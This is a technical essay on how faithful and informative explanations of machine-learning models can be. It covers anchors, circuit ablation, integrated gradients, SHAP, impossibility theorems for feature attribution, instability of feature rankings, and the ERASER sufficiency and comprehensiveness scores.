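# How faithful and how informative an explanation of a model can be

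## What makes an explanation faithful and what makes it informative

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input x, such as a loan application or the start of a sentence, and returns an output f(x), such as a decision or a guess at the next word. In a neural network, millions or billions of learned numbers called weights determine this function. People want explanations because they cannot see from the weights why one applicant got a loan and another did not. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation broadly, as the information that a model provides to its user. An explanation may be a list of the input features that mattered most, a simple rule that imitates the model, or a map of the internal parts that produce the output.

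US lenders must give a rejected applicant the "principal reasons" for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets the rules as requiring the reasons that actually determined the scoring model's output. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that safety guarantees based on the study of a model's internals require similarly faithful explanations.

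An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. If a developer trains a text generator on explanations that humans wrote, its output will sound like a human explanation whether or not the model reasons that way. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of it.

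Asking users whether an explanation is right does not establish that it is faithful, because a person who could tell would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions does not establish this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to the model's mistakes, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

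"What the model actually computes" can mean the outputs it gives or the steps it takes to reach them. One program might find 3 × 4 by multiplying and another by adding 4 three times. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also goes through the same steps. Most scores in use test behaviour, sometimes under interventions on the model's internals, and researchers treat agreement as evidence about the steps.

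Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on what it claims. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and an explanation of the model's positive verdict highlights only "superb". The highlight may well be correct if it means that this word is enough for the verdict, but it may be wrong if it means that the verdict depends on the word, because "excellent" would have been enough on its own. Shanklin and colleagues argue that one can assess faithfulness only against a definite claim, and that highlights and importance scores often don't specify one. They show that any two of three published scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

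### Why being right and saying much pull apart

An explanation is more informative the more possible models it rules out. "Income affects the decision" rules out only models that ignore income. "The model refuses everyone who earns under $30,000, whatever else is in the application" rules out far more, so it is also easier to refute.

The philosopher Karl Popper made this point about scientific theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out, he held that a theory's content and its probability vary inversely. The reason is elementary. For any two claims A and B,

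$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \le P(A).$$

If there is a 90% chance that a model uses income, and an 80% chance, given that, that it ignores postcodes, the chance that both hold is 72%. Someone who wants only to be right should therefore drop the second claim, and then weaken the first. Popper concluded that science should not simply prefer the more probable theory. It should look for improbable statements that nevertheless come close to the truth. (Content alone is no virtue, since a wild falsehood has plenty of it.)

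Weather forecasting shows the same problem more clearly. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, and forecaster A gives a 50% chance of rain every day, while forecaster B gives 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) uses such a pair to show that both can be perfectly calibrated even though A's forecasts are useless, because A only gives the base rate, the overall frequency of rain.

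The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, does tell them apart. A gets 0.25 and B gets 0, the best possible score. *Calibeating* (2022) explains the difference by splitting the score into a calibration part, which is zero for both, and a refinement part, which measures how much the weather still varies among days with the same forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. But more informative forecasts are harder to keep calibrated, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) observes.

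For a neural network, the equivalent of the base rate is a statement like "the model computes something from its input", which is true of every model and so excludes none. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal test of whether an explanation excludes anything. It also offers a clearer example, an "explanation" of f(x) that just returns f(x). This is perfectly faithful but tells the user nothing beyond the prediction itself. Some recent definitions of faithfulness would reject it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, requires a faithful explanation to help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs, which this one does not do.

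A complete copy of the weights is the other extreme. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) points out that such a copy is always available and always exact. It also has enormous information content, because it excludes every function but one. But a reader who has it understands the model no better than before. So an explanation has to be simple enough to use as well as accurate and informative, and some scoring schemes penalize its length in bits.

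### Precision and coverage

*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) names three properties of a usable explanation: coverage, or how often people think they can predict the model; precision, or how often they are then right; and effort. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a method based on precision and coverage. An anchor is an if-then rule that is nearly sufficient for a model's output. In the paper's running example, a model judges the sentence "This movie is not bad" to be positive, and the anchor is the rule that if "not" and "bad" both occur, the output is positive.

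To test a rule A for an input x, the method generates variants z of the input. For text, it replaces words with others of the same part of speech. Write D for the distribution of these variants, D(z|A) for the distribution when the words in the rule stay fixed, and A(z) = 1 when the rule applies to z. Then

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\big], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\big[A(z)\big].$$

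Among the variants that satisfy the rule, precision is the share that get the same output as x. Coverage is the share of all variants that satisfy the rule. The algorithm looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is, with high probability, at least 95%. This is the same as the forecasters' method, with coverage in place of sharpness.

The coverage term matters because a rule that lists every feature of x has perfect precision. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that such a rule is always a valid anchor but is of little use. Some anchors come close to this in practice. For one man in a census dataset, whom the model narrowly predicted to earn more than $50,000, the anchor needed nine of the twelve recorded attributes.

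The averages also show how little precision reveals about scope, meaning the inputs, behaviours and model parts that an explanation claims to cover:

| Model | Average precision | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, loan outcomes | 99.7% | 28.6% |
| Boosted decision trees, re-arrest | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Neural network, re-arrest | 93.4% | 1.1% |

The three precisions are within about six points of one another, but the coverages differ by a factor of 26. A reader can recover some coverage by collecting several anchors. For the boosted trees that predicted re-arrest, ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half the cases.

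Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases or answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, the students answered 43.1% of the census cases and got all of those right. After seeing one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that scores each feature's weight near a single input, they answered 89.2% and got 68.3% of those right. LIME therefore led to more correct predictions overall, roughly 61% of all cases against 43%, but also to many confident mistakes, so which explanation is preferable depends on how harmful a mistake is.

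An explanation can have high precision and coverage and still be uninformative. If a model refuses 96 of every 100 applicants, an empty rule, meaning one with no conditions, has 96% precision and 100% coverage as an explanation of any refusal. A score should therefore be compared with the score an empty rule would get. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their models on balanced data, so an empty rule would have had a precision near 50%, and 94.8% is a large improvement on that. However, Günther and colleagues prove that an imperfect anchor does not support firm conclusions about new cases unless the model is already known to be simple.

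"Baseline" can also mean a reference input. Measuring how much a feature contributed requires comparing its presence with its absence, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) represents absence with a neutral input, such as an all-black image.

### Five ways to claim little

Defining absence is also a problem inside the network. Ablation means replacing part of a model's internal signal with zero, with an average, or with the value it takes on another input. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out some behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

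Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-2 small, an early language model, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Their circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Setting the other heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual output. So they replaced each of those outputs with the head's average output over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. That average erases which names appeared but preserves the grammar, and the circuit receives whatever the average preserves without having to compute it.

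The choice of ablation can matter a lot. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds that the worse one sometimes gets the better faithfulness score. In one group of tests with zero ablation, choosing the circuit with the better score in these misranked cases lowered performance on new inputs by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

That failure concerns circuits of the same size. Researchers can also raise a faithfulness score by claiming less, in at least five ways. The GPT-2 work, which is unusually open about its limits, includes examples of most of them.

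1. Cover fewer inputs. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, so their results are silent on names in other kinds of sentence. The limiting case is a single input, where, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes, a circuit can agree with the model while computing a vastly different function.

2. Keep larger parts of the model. A "circuit" of all 144 heads would match the model exactly and single out nothing. In a milder form of this, Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers, which process each position separately, intact throughout, although the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first.

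3. Measure behaviour more coarsely. One of their two measures compares only the model's scores for the two names. GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, yet gives it an average probability of just 49%. A circuit could match the model on that comparison and put the rest of the probability on quite different words.

4. Speak more vaguely. "These heads deal with names" fits the heads that promote the correct name. It fits equally well the heads that Wang and colleagues found pushing against it.

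5. Allow a freer mapping between explanation and model. Any explanation in words needs some translation into the numbers inside the network, and a flexible enough translation will make almost anything fit. In a natural language autoencoder, one component describes an internal state in text and another rebuilds the state from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that the text could become a private code, which the second component can invert and no human can read.

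Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation and must fail somewhere, so researchers should ask how faithful it is for particular tasks and regions of input instead of demanding perfection everywhere. That standard seems right to me, but it requires each claim to state which tasks and inputs it covers, because the test is easier to pass on a smaller region.

### Two meanings of "completeness"

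In this literature, "completeness" has two unrelated technical meanings, rather than simply meaning that an explanation says enough.

Additive completeness is a rule about attributions, the numbers that give each input feature its share of the credit for an output. Sundararajan and colleagues state it as

$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x'),$$

where a_i is the share of feature i, F is the model and x′ is the baseline input. If a model gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "dog" and gives the black image 0.1, the shares of all the pixels must add up to 0.8.

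A circuit is complete if it behaves like the full model when the same parts are removed from both. For Wang and colleagues, a circuit should contain everything the model uses for the task. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the usual ones are removed. A circuit without these backup heads can closely match the intact model and still be incomplete, because the two behave differently once the usual heads are removed from both.

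Authors also commonly use "completeness" more loosely. *Explaining Explanations* calls an explanation more complete when it lets people predict the model's behavior in more situations. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors use the word as a synonym for faithfulness.

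## Attributions that add up to the model's output

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.4, while the average applicant gets 0.6. A feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the input features. Here it might give −0.25 to the applicant's income, −0.05 to a short employment history and +0.10 to savings. These add up to −0.2, the gap between this applicant's score and the average, so the attribution satisfies additive completeness. Many other divisions would also add up to −0.2, and two of the most common methods divide the gap differently.

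### Integrated gradients and SHAP

A model's gradient is the list of its slopes, one per feature, where a slope is the rate at which the output changes as that feature alone changes. In a linear model the slopes are the same everywhere, and multiplying each one by the feature's value gives a sensible attribution. In a neural network the slopes vary from one input to the next. The slope at the input may be zero even though the feature did a lot to raise the output on the way there. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore move in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, average each feature's slope along the way, and multiply that average by the distance the feature has moved. They call the result integrated gradients:

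$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Additive completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the output's slope with respect to that feature times the rate at which the feature changes. Integrating this rate over the whole line gives F(x) − F(x′). In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to approximate the integral.

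Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which adapts the Shapley value, a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine someone who learns the applicant's features one at a time and guesses the model's score after each. The first guess, before learning anything, is the model's average output. Each new feature moves the guess, and the last one brings it to f(x). How far a feature moves the guess depends on what the person already knows, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With n features, the attribution of feature i is

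$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where N is the set of all features and v(S) is the model's average output over inputs that share the applicant's values for the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In every order the moves add up to f(x) minus the average output, so the averages do too. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy". Because v(S) is hard to estimate, the most widely used software fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones. It may therefore run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

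Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because it averages over the two orders in which the features can be raised from 0, and the output changes only when the second one is raised. Both sets of attributions add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is "somewhat subjective".

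### Why the axioms seemed to guarantee a good explanation

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. For instance, deleting the highlighted pixels may lower a model's score only because the model has never seen such a damaged picture. A method that provably satisfies the right axioms would not need such a test.

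Additive completeness has been described as a check that a method's attributions account for all of the model's output, which matters most when people use the output number itself, such as an insurance premium. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that the axiom lets a user read each attribution as a portion of the change in output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the axiom also gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign.

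A second axiom, linearity, applies to models that are weighted sums of other models. If a lender's score is 70% one network's output and 30% another's, each feature's attribution should be 70% of its attribution in the first plus 30% of its attribution in the second. Under a third axiom, any feature the model ignores gets an attribution of zero. Together, the three axioms imply that if a model adds up separate functions of income, savings and so on, the attribution for income must be the one the income function would get by itself.

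Uniqueness theorems seemed to strengthen the case for these attributions. Lundberg and Lee state that only one additive attribution has local accuracy, gives missing features zero, and never lowers a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They drew on earlier game theory, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) later supplied the proof that their paper lacked. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path from baseline to input that always treats interchangeable features alike.

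So two different methods are each the unique answer to slightly different requirements. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the Shapley value itself has many versions, which differ in how they use the model and the training data. These versions give very different attributions, which they think makes the uniqueness result meaningless. Some also give credit to features that the model never uses. If a model uses only income, but income and postcode are correlated, learning the postcode changes the best guess of the income, and so of the score. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it would give the postcode credit for that change. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead criticizes methods that satisfy the usual axioms for tending to produce similar attributions.

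Additive completeness is a weak requirement on its own. Dividing the difference F(x) − F(x′) equally among the n features satisfies it for every model. These equal shares also satisfy linearity and treat interchangeable features alike, but they contain no information about the model beyond its outputs at two inputs. The axiom about ignored features rules out this trivial explanation. But even attributions that satisfy the full set of axioms do not determine how the model responds to changes in a feature near the input.

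### Three functions with the same attribution

One feature is enough to see this. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider three models:

$$f(t) = t, \qquad g(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & t \le 0.5 \\ 2 - t & t > 0.5 \end{cases}, \qquad h(t) = \min(2t,\, 1).$$

All three functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so with a single feature, additive completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in every case. For g, integrated gradients averages a slope of 3 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second half, which gives 1. But if t is an applicant's income and the output is a loan score, an applicant at t = 1 who earned a little more would get a higher score from f, a lower one from g and the same one from h.

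SHAP usually compares the model's output with an average over the data instead of with one baseline. If incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average outputs of f, g and h are 0.5, 1 and 0.75. Subtracting these from 1 gives the attributions.

| Model | Attribution, baseline 0 | Attribution, evenly spread baseline | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| g | 1 | 0 | −1 |
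| h | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The attributions now differ, but they don't reflect the slopes any better. Income gets an attribution of zero in g, although g is as sensitive to income as f is, and a positive one in h, although a small change in income has no effect on h's output.

The function h is a rescaled version of an example that Sundararajan and colleagues use to argue for their approach. Their network returns x when x is below 1, and returns 1 otherwise. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient at the input is zero, which they count as a failure of the gradient method because the feature raised the output from 0 to 1. But zero is the right answer for someone deciding whether to increase the feature further.

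### Attributions and random guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. They consider a user who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near the input. The user may want to find out which way to change a feature to get a better decision (recourse), or to check for a spurious feature, such as an X-ray watermark that affects the diagnosis.

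They treat each task as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with income near this applicant, and the alternative that it falls. The user looks at the attribution and either rejects the null hypothesis or keeps it, and this decision may be partly random. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1, while those of a perfect test would add up to 2.

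The main theorem is that, under two assumptions, any test that relies only on an attribution satisfying additive completeness and linearity has

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Bilodeau and colleagues use "linearity" to mean that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone, as described above. Their first assumption is that the baseline gives some weight to inputs outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. When the baseline is the training data, one example outside the neighbourhood is enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and for linear models these attributions give the correct slopes.

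To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input and change the function farther away until the attribution takes whatever value they want. Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any attribution, so whichever two local behaviours the user wants to tell apart, there are models that differ in exactly this way and have the same attribution. This is stronger than showing that some pair of models shares an attribution, which is unremarkable because every summary loses information. The functions f and g above are a simple example, because both give an attribution of 1 with baseline 0. If the user rejects "rising" with probability τ on seeing a 1, the specificity is at most 1 − τ because of f, and the sensitivity is at most τ because of g.

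A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages over simple families of models. One such family is F(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. At the input x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 3/4, the attribution is a/4 − 1. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens for about 31% of models.

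The plain gradient does better on one of these tasks, which is determining whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. A test based on the gradient does this with perfect specificity and sensitivity, while methods with additive completeness and linearity still cannot guarantee better results than guessing. However, the gradient can be misleading about larger changes.

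Users do draw such conclusions from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' overall survival. The function g has an attribution of zero but a slope of −1, so that inference is unsafe without further knowledge of the model.

#### The experiments

The theorem covers every model in a rich class, but ordinary training might produce only the well-behaved ones. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the model's output. This gave them correct answers for two tasks: whether raising or lowering the feature increases the output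 more, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried 40 decision thresholds for each attribution method.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. For integrated gradients, an all-zero baseline was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum, although both were often near chance. The gradient, LIME and a smoothed gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, no method did much better than chance.

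The results on tables are more informative than those on images. In the image experiments each feature was a single pixel, but people who look at a heat map over a photograph usually care about whole regions. The tables had around ten features each, which is much closer to a loan application. On these, SHAP and integrated gradients did badly where simpler methods sometimes succeeded.

#### Asking the model directly

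Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough nearby inputs to answer it. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output moves by 1% somewhere in that range, it must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range. Testing eleven random values in the range will then detect a change with a probability above 90%, and will never detect one if the model ignores the feature.

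The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark might appear, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for the same reliability. That is feasible for a small model, but the method also requires knowing a limit on how fast the output can change.

### What an explanation leaves possible

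Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution answers a particular question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation tells the user anything substantial about the model beyond its prediction. They start from a class 𝓕 of functions that the user considers possible, for example all decision trees with at most three levels of yes-or-no splits. Once the user knows the prediction at an input x₀, the functions still possible are

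$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

Write E(f, x₀) for the explanation of f at x₀. Once the user has seen it, a smaller set may remain:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}.$$

If the two sets are equal, the explanation excludes nothing and is trivial. But excluding a few functions doesn't make it useful. A decision tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero excludes only trees with a split exactly at x₀. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set of remaining functions.

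Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Draw n random inputs, label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average agreement over many repetitions:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right],$$

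where σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ and "sup" picks out the best function. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit every labelling scores 1. A class with a single function scores 0, because a fixed function agrees with random labels as often as it disagrees. So when an explanation lowers the complexity, it limits what the model can do at other inputs. For linear functions the reduction is as large as it can be, since the prediction and the gradient together leave only one function.

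For richer classes, Günther and colleagues find that common explanations often produce no reduction at all:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials; linear functions with tiny, steep wiggles | Linear functions; functions with limits on their slopes and on how fast the slopes change |
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth; sums of such trees with one feature each | Decision trees of limited depth |
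| Some input that gets a different decision | Trees of unlimited depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input that gets a different decision | None of these classes | Trees of unlimited depth; all continuous functions |

The paper's result on imperfect anchors follows the same pattern. The nearest input with a different decision is informative even for very rich classes, because every input closer to x₀ must get the same decision as x₀, which fixes the model's decision over a whole region. Practical software rarely gives this guarantee, since it usually searches for any nearby input that changes the decision, not necessarily the nearest one.

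The SHAP result is more surprising than the one for gradients, because SHAP averages the model's output over large parts of the input space. But the SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. When features are continuous, a randomly drawn input almost never shares one. A deep enough tree can put each of the n random inputs in its own tiny region, give that region any label, and use the rest of the space to produce the required SHAP values.

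The failure occurs even when SHAP's attribution is completely faithful to the model. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution relative to its average. But if those functions can be trees of unlimited depth, the attribution at one input leaves the model's behaviour at other inputs open. Knowing the contribution of an income of $40,000, for example, implies nothing about the contribution of $41,000.

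"Informative" is also a low standard, because any strict reduction in complexity counts. For trees of limited depth, the proof that SHAP is informative uses only the fact that its values add up to the prediction minus the model's average output. Subtracting their total from the prediction gives that average, and knowing the average rules out some trees. The information that the proof guarantees may therefore have nothing to do with which features mattered.

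#### Two ways to make an explanation informative

One repair is to assume that the model is simpler. For gradients, the user needs to limit how fast slopes can change as well as how steep the model can be, because a limit on steepness alone would still let the slope change abruptly just beyond x₀. If a feature's slope is 1 at the input and can change by at most β for each unit that the feature moves, the output will keep rising for at least 1/β units. With β = 0.5 that is two units, and with β = 1,000 it is a thousandth of a unit. Günther and colleagues leave open how small β has to be for an explanation to be useful in practice.

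Limiting a model's steepness does not fix SHAP's problems either. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds under such a limit, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds that the problems persist both under that limit and for models that are differentiable any number of times.

The second repair adds information to the explanation. Along with the gradient at x₀, the developer could state a radius within which the gradient changes no faster than a given rate. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes the gradient informative even when the user knows nothing about the model except a limit on its steepness. But most of the information then comes from the guarantee, which the user cannot check by looking at the explanation. The developer or an auditor has to establish it separately.

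### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

People often reduce attributions to a ranking of features by overall importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) proves a limit on such rankings when features are correlated. In its example, a credit model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. If a lender retrains the model 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

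According to the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking stays the same across retrained models. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to additive completeness, as Caraker and colleagues point out in a footnote.

The proof takes a few lines and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean. Suppose income has a larger attribution than the debt ratio in one trained model and a smaller one in another. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say income. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

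This is a different failure from the one that Bilodeau and colleagues describe. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model. If two models really do rely on different features, two different rankings are the right result, and the instability is a fact about training. (Their paper also misdescribes the earlier theorem as proving that additive completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both, and the theorem is that satisfying both does not ensure a useful answer.)

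Given the theorem, one option is to give up completeness and leave some pairs unranked. Caraker and colleagues tested this on synthetic data by measuring how often the order of two correlated features flipped between training runs. One method averaged SHAP values over 25 models, and another ranked two features only if their confidence intervals did not overlap.

| Method | Flips at correlation 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
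|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Average over 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Only pairs with separate intervals | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | About 22 of 40 |

Declining to rank some pairs makes the remaining rankings much more repeatable, but it leaves almost half the pairs undecided. At a correlation of 0.9, declining to rank some pairs was only slightly better than averaging. The paper's summary gives a flip rate below 1% when averaging 25 or more models, but the paper's own table does not support this. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models.

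A method could also be perfectly stable if it declared every pair of features a tie. Caraker and colleagues count a tie as zero unfaithfulness because it asserts no order, so this trivial explanation would pass on that measure too. They calculate that a full ranking of five interchangeable features carries 6.9 bits of information about a particular model, all of which a five-way tie discards. A stability score is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of pairs that the method ranks, just as an anchor's precision is meaningful only alongside its coverage.

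Even if income and the debt ratio tie across retrained models, the model the lender actually uses may depend heavily on income and hardly at all on the debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues suggest that lenders tell rejected applicants that the two are jointly the main risk factors. That explanation would be repeatable, but it could be wrong if the law requires the reasons that determined the output of the lender's model. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend showing that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

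### The question that the axioms pose

None of these results shows that integrated gradients or SHAP computes the wrong number. Lundberg and Lee say that SHAP values explain how to get from the model's average output to its output for this input. In the one-feature example, moving t from 0 to 1 raised all three functions by 1, so an attribution of 1 is correct. A customer who asks why an insurance premium is $200 above the standard one wants the $200 explained, and the slope of the pricing model at that customer's details would not explain it.

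*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) defends Shapley values as an efficient summary of many counterfactuals, the outputs the model would give if features were different. It proposes letting the user's purpose determine which counterfactuals to include. For example, a rejected applicant might want to be compared with successful applicants of the same age instead of with everyone in the training data. Different comparisons answer different questions, so different attributions for the same applicant need not contradict each other.

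Günther and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own work, that a local explanation should concern only the decision at hand. They reply that every practical method also examines the model at other inputs, so its explanations necessarily restrict what the model can do there. They also think that judging a method formally is very hard, perhaps impossible, if each explanation stands alone. This is a good reason to expect more from an explanation, but it does not refute the defence, because an account of one past difference can be correct without predicting anything else.

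Even on this defence, though, attributions are only modestly informative. With one feature, the attribution is just the difference between two outputs, which anyone could get by running the model twice. With several features, the method adds information by dividing the difference among them, but how it divides joint effects depends partly on convention. In the example of min(x₁, x₂), the shares are 1 and 0 under one convention and 1/2 each under the other. A user therefore needs to know both the baseline and the rule for dividing joint effects to interpret the numbers. An applicant who wants to know whether earning another $5,000 would help doesn't need attributions if the lender will run the model again with the higher income.

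## Testing highlighted inputs by keeping them or deleting them

Running the model again on a changed input is also the usual way to test an explanation that highlights part of the input. Researchers call such a highlight a rationale. It is a subset of the input, usually some of the words in a text, that supports the model's output. Some systems choose the words directly, while others start from an attribution and highlight the words with the largest numbers. If the highlight is right, the model should give much the same output when it sees only the highlighted words, and should lose confidence when it sees everything else. (Researchers test circuits in a similar way, by keeping or ablating parts of the model instead of parts of the input.)

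### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. The tasks include judging film reviews and checking claims against Wikipedia. Let j be the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and let m(x)ⱼ be the probability it gives to that class. Write r for the highlighted words and x∖r for the text without them. Then

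$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j.$$

A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means that the highlighted words alone preserve the prediction. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that deleting those words weakens the prediction. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a review being positive when given the full text, 85% when given only the highlighted words, and 30% when given only the rest. The sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and the comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

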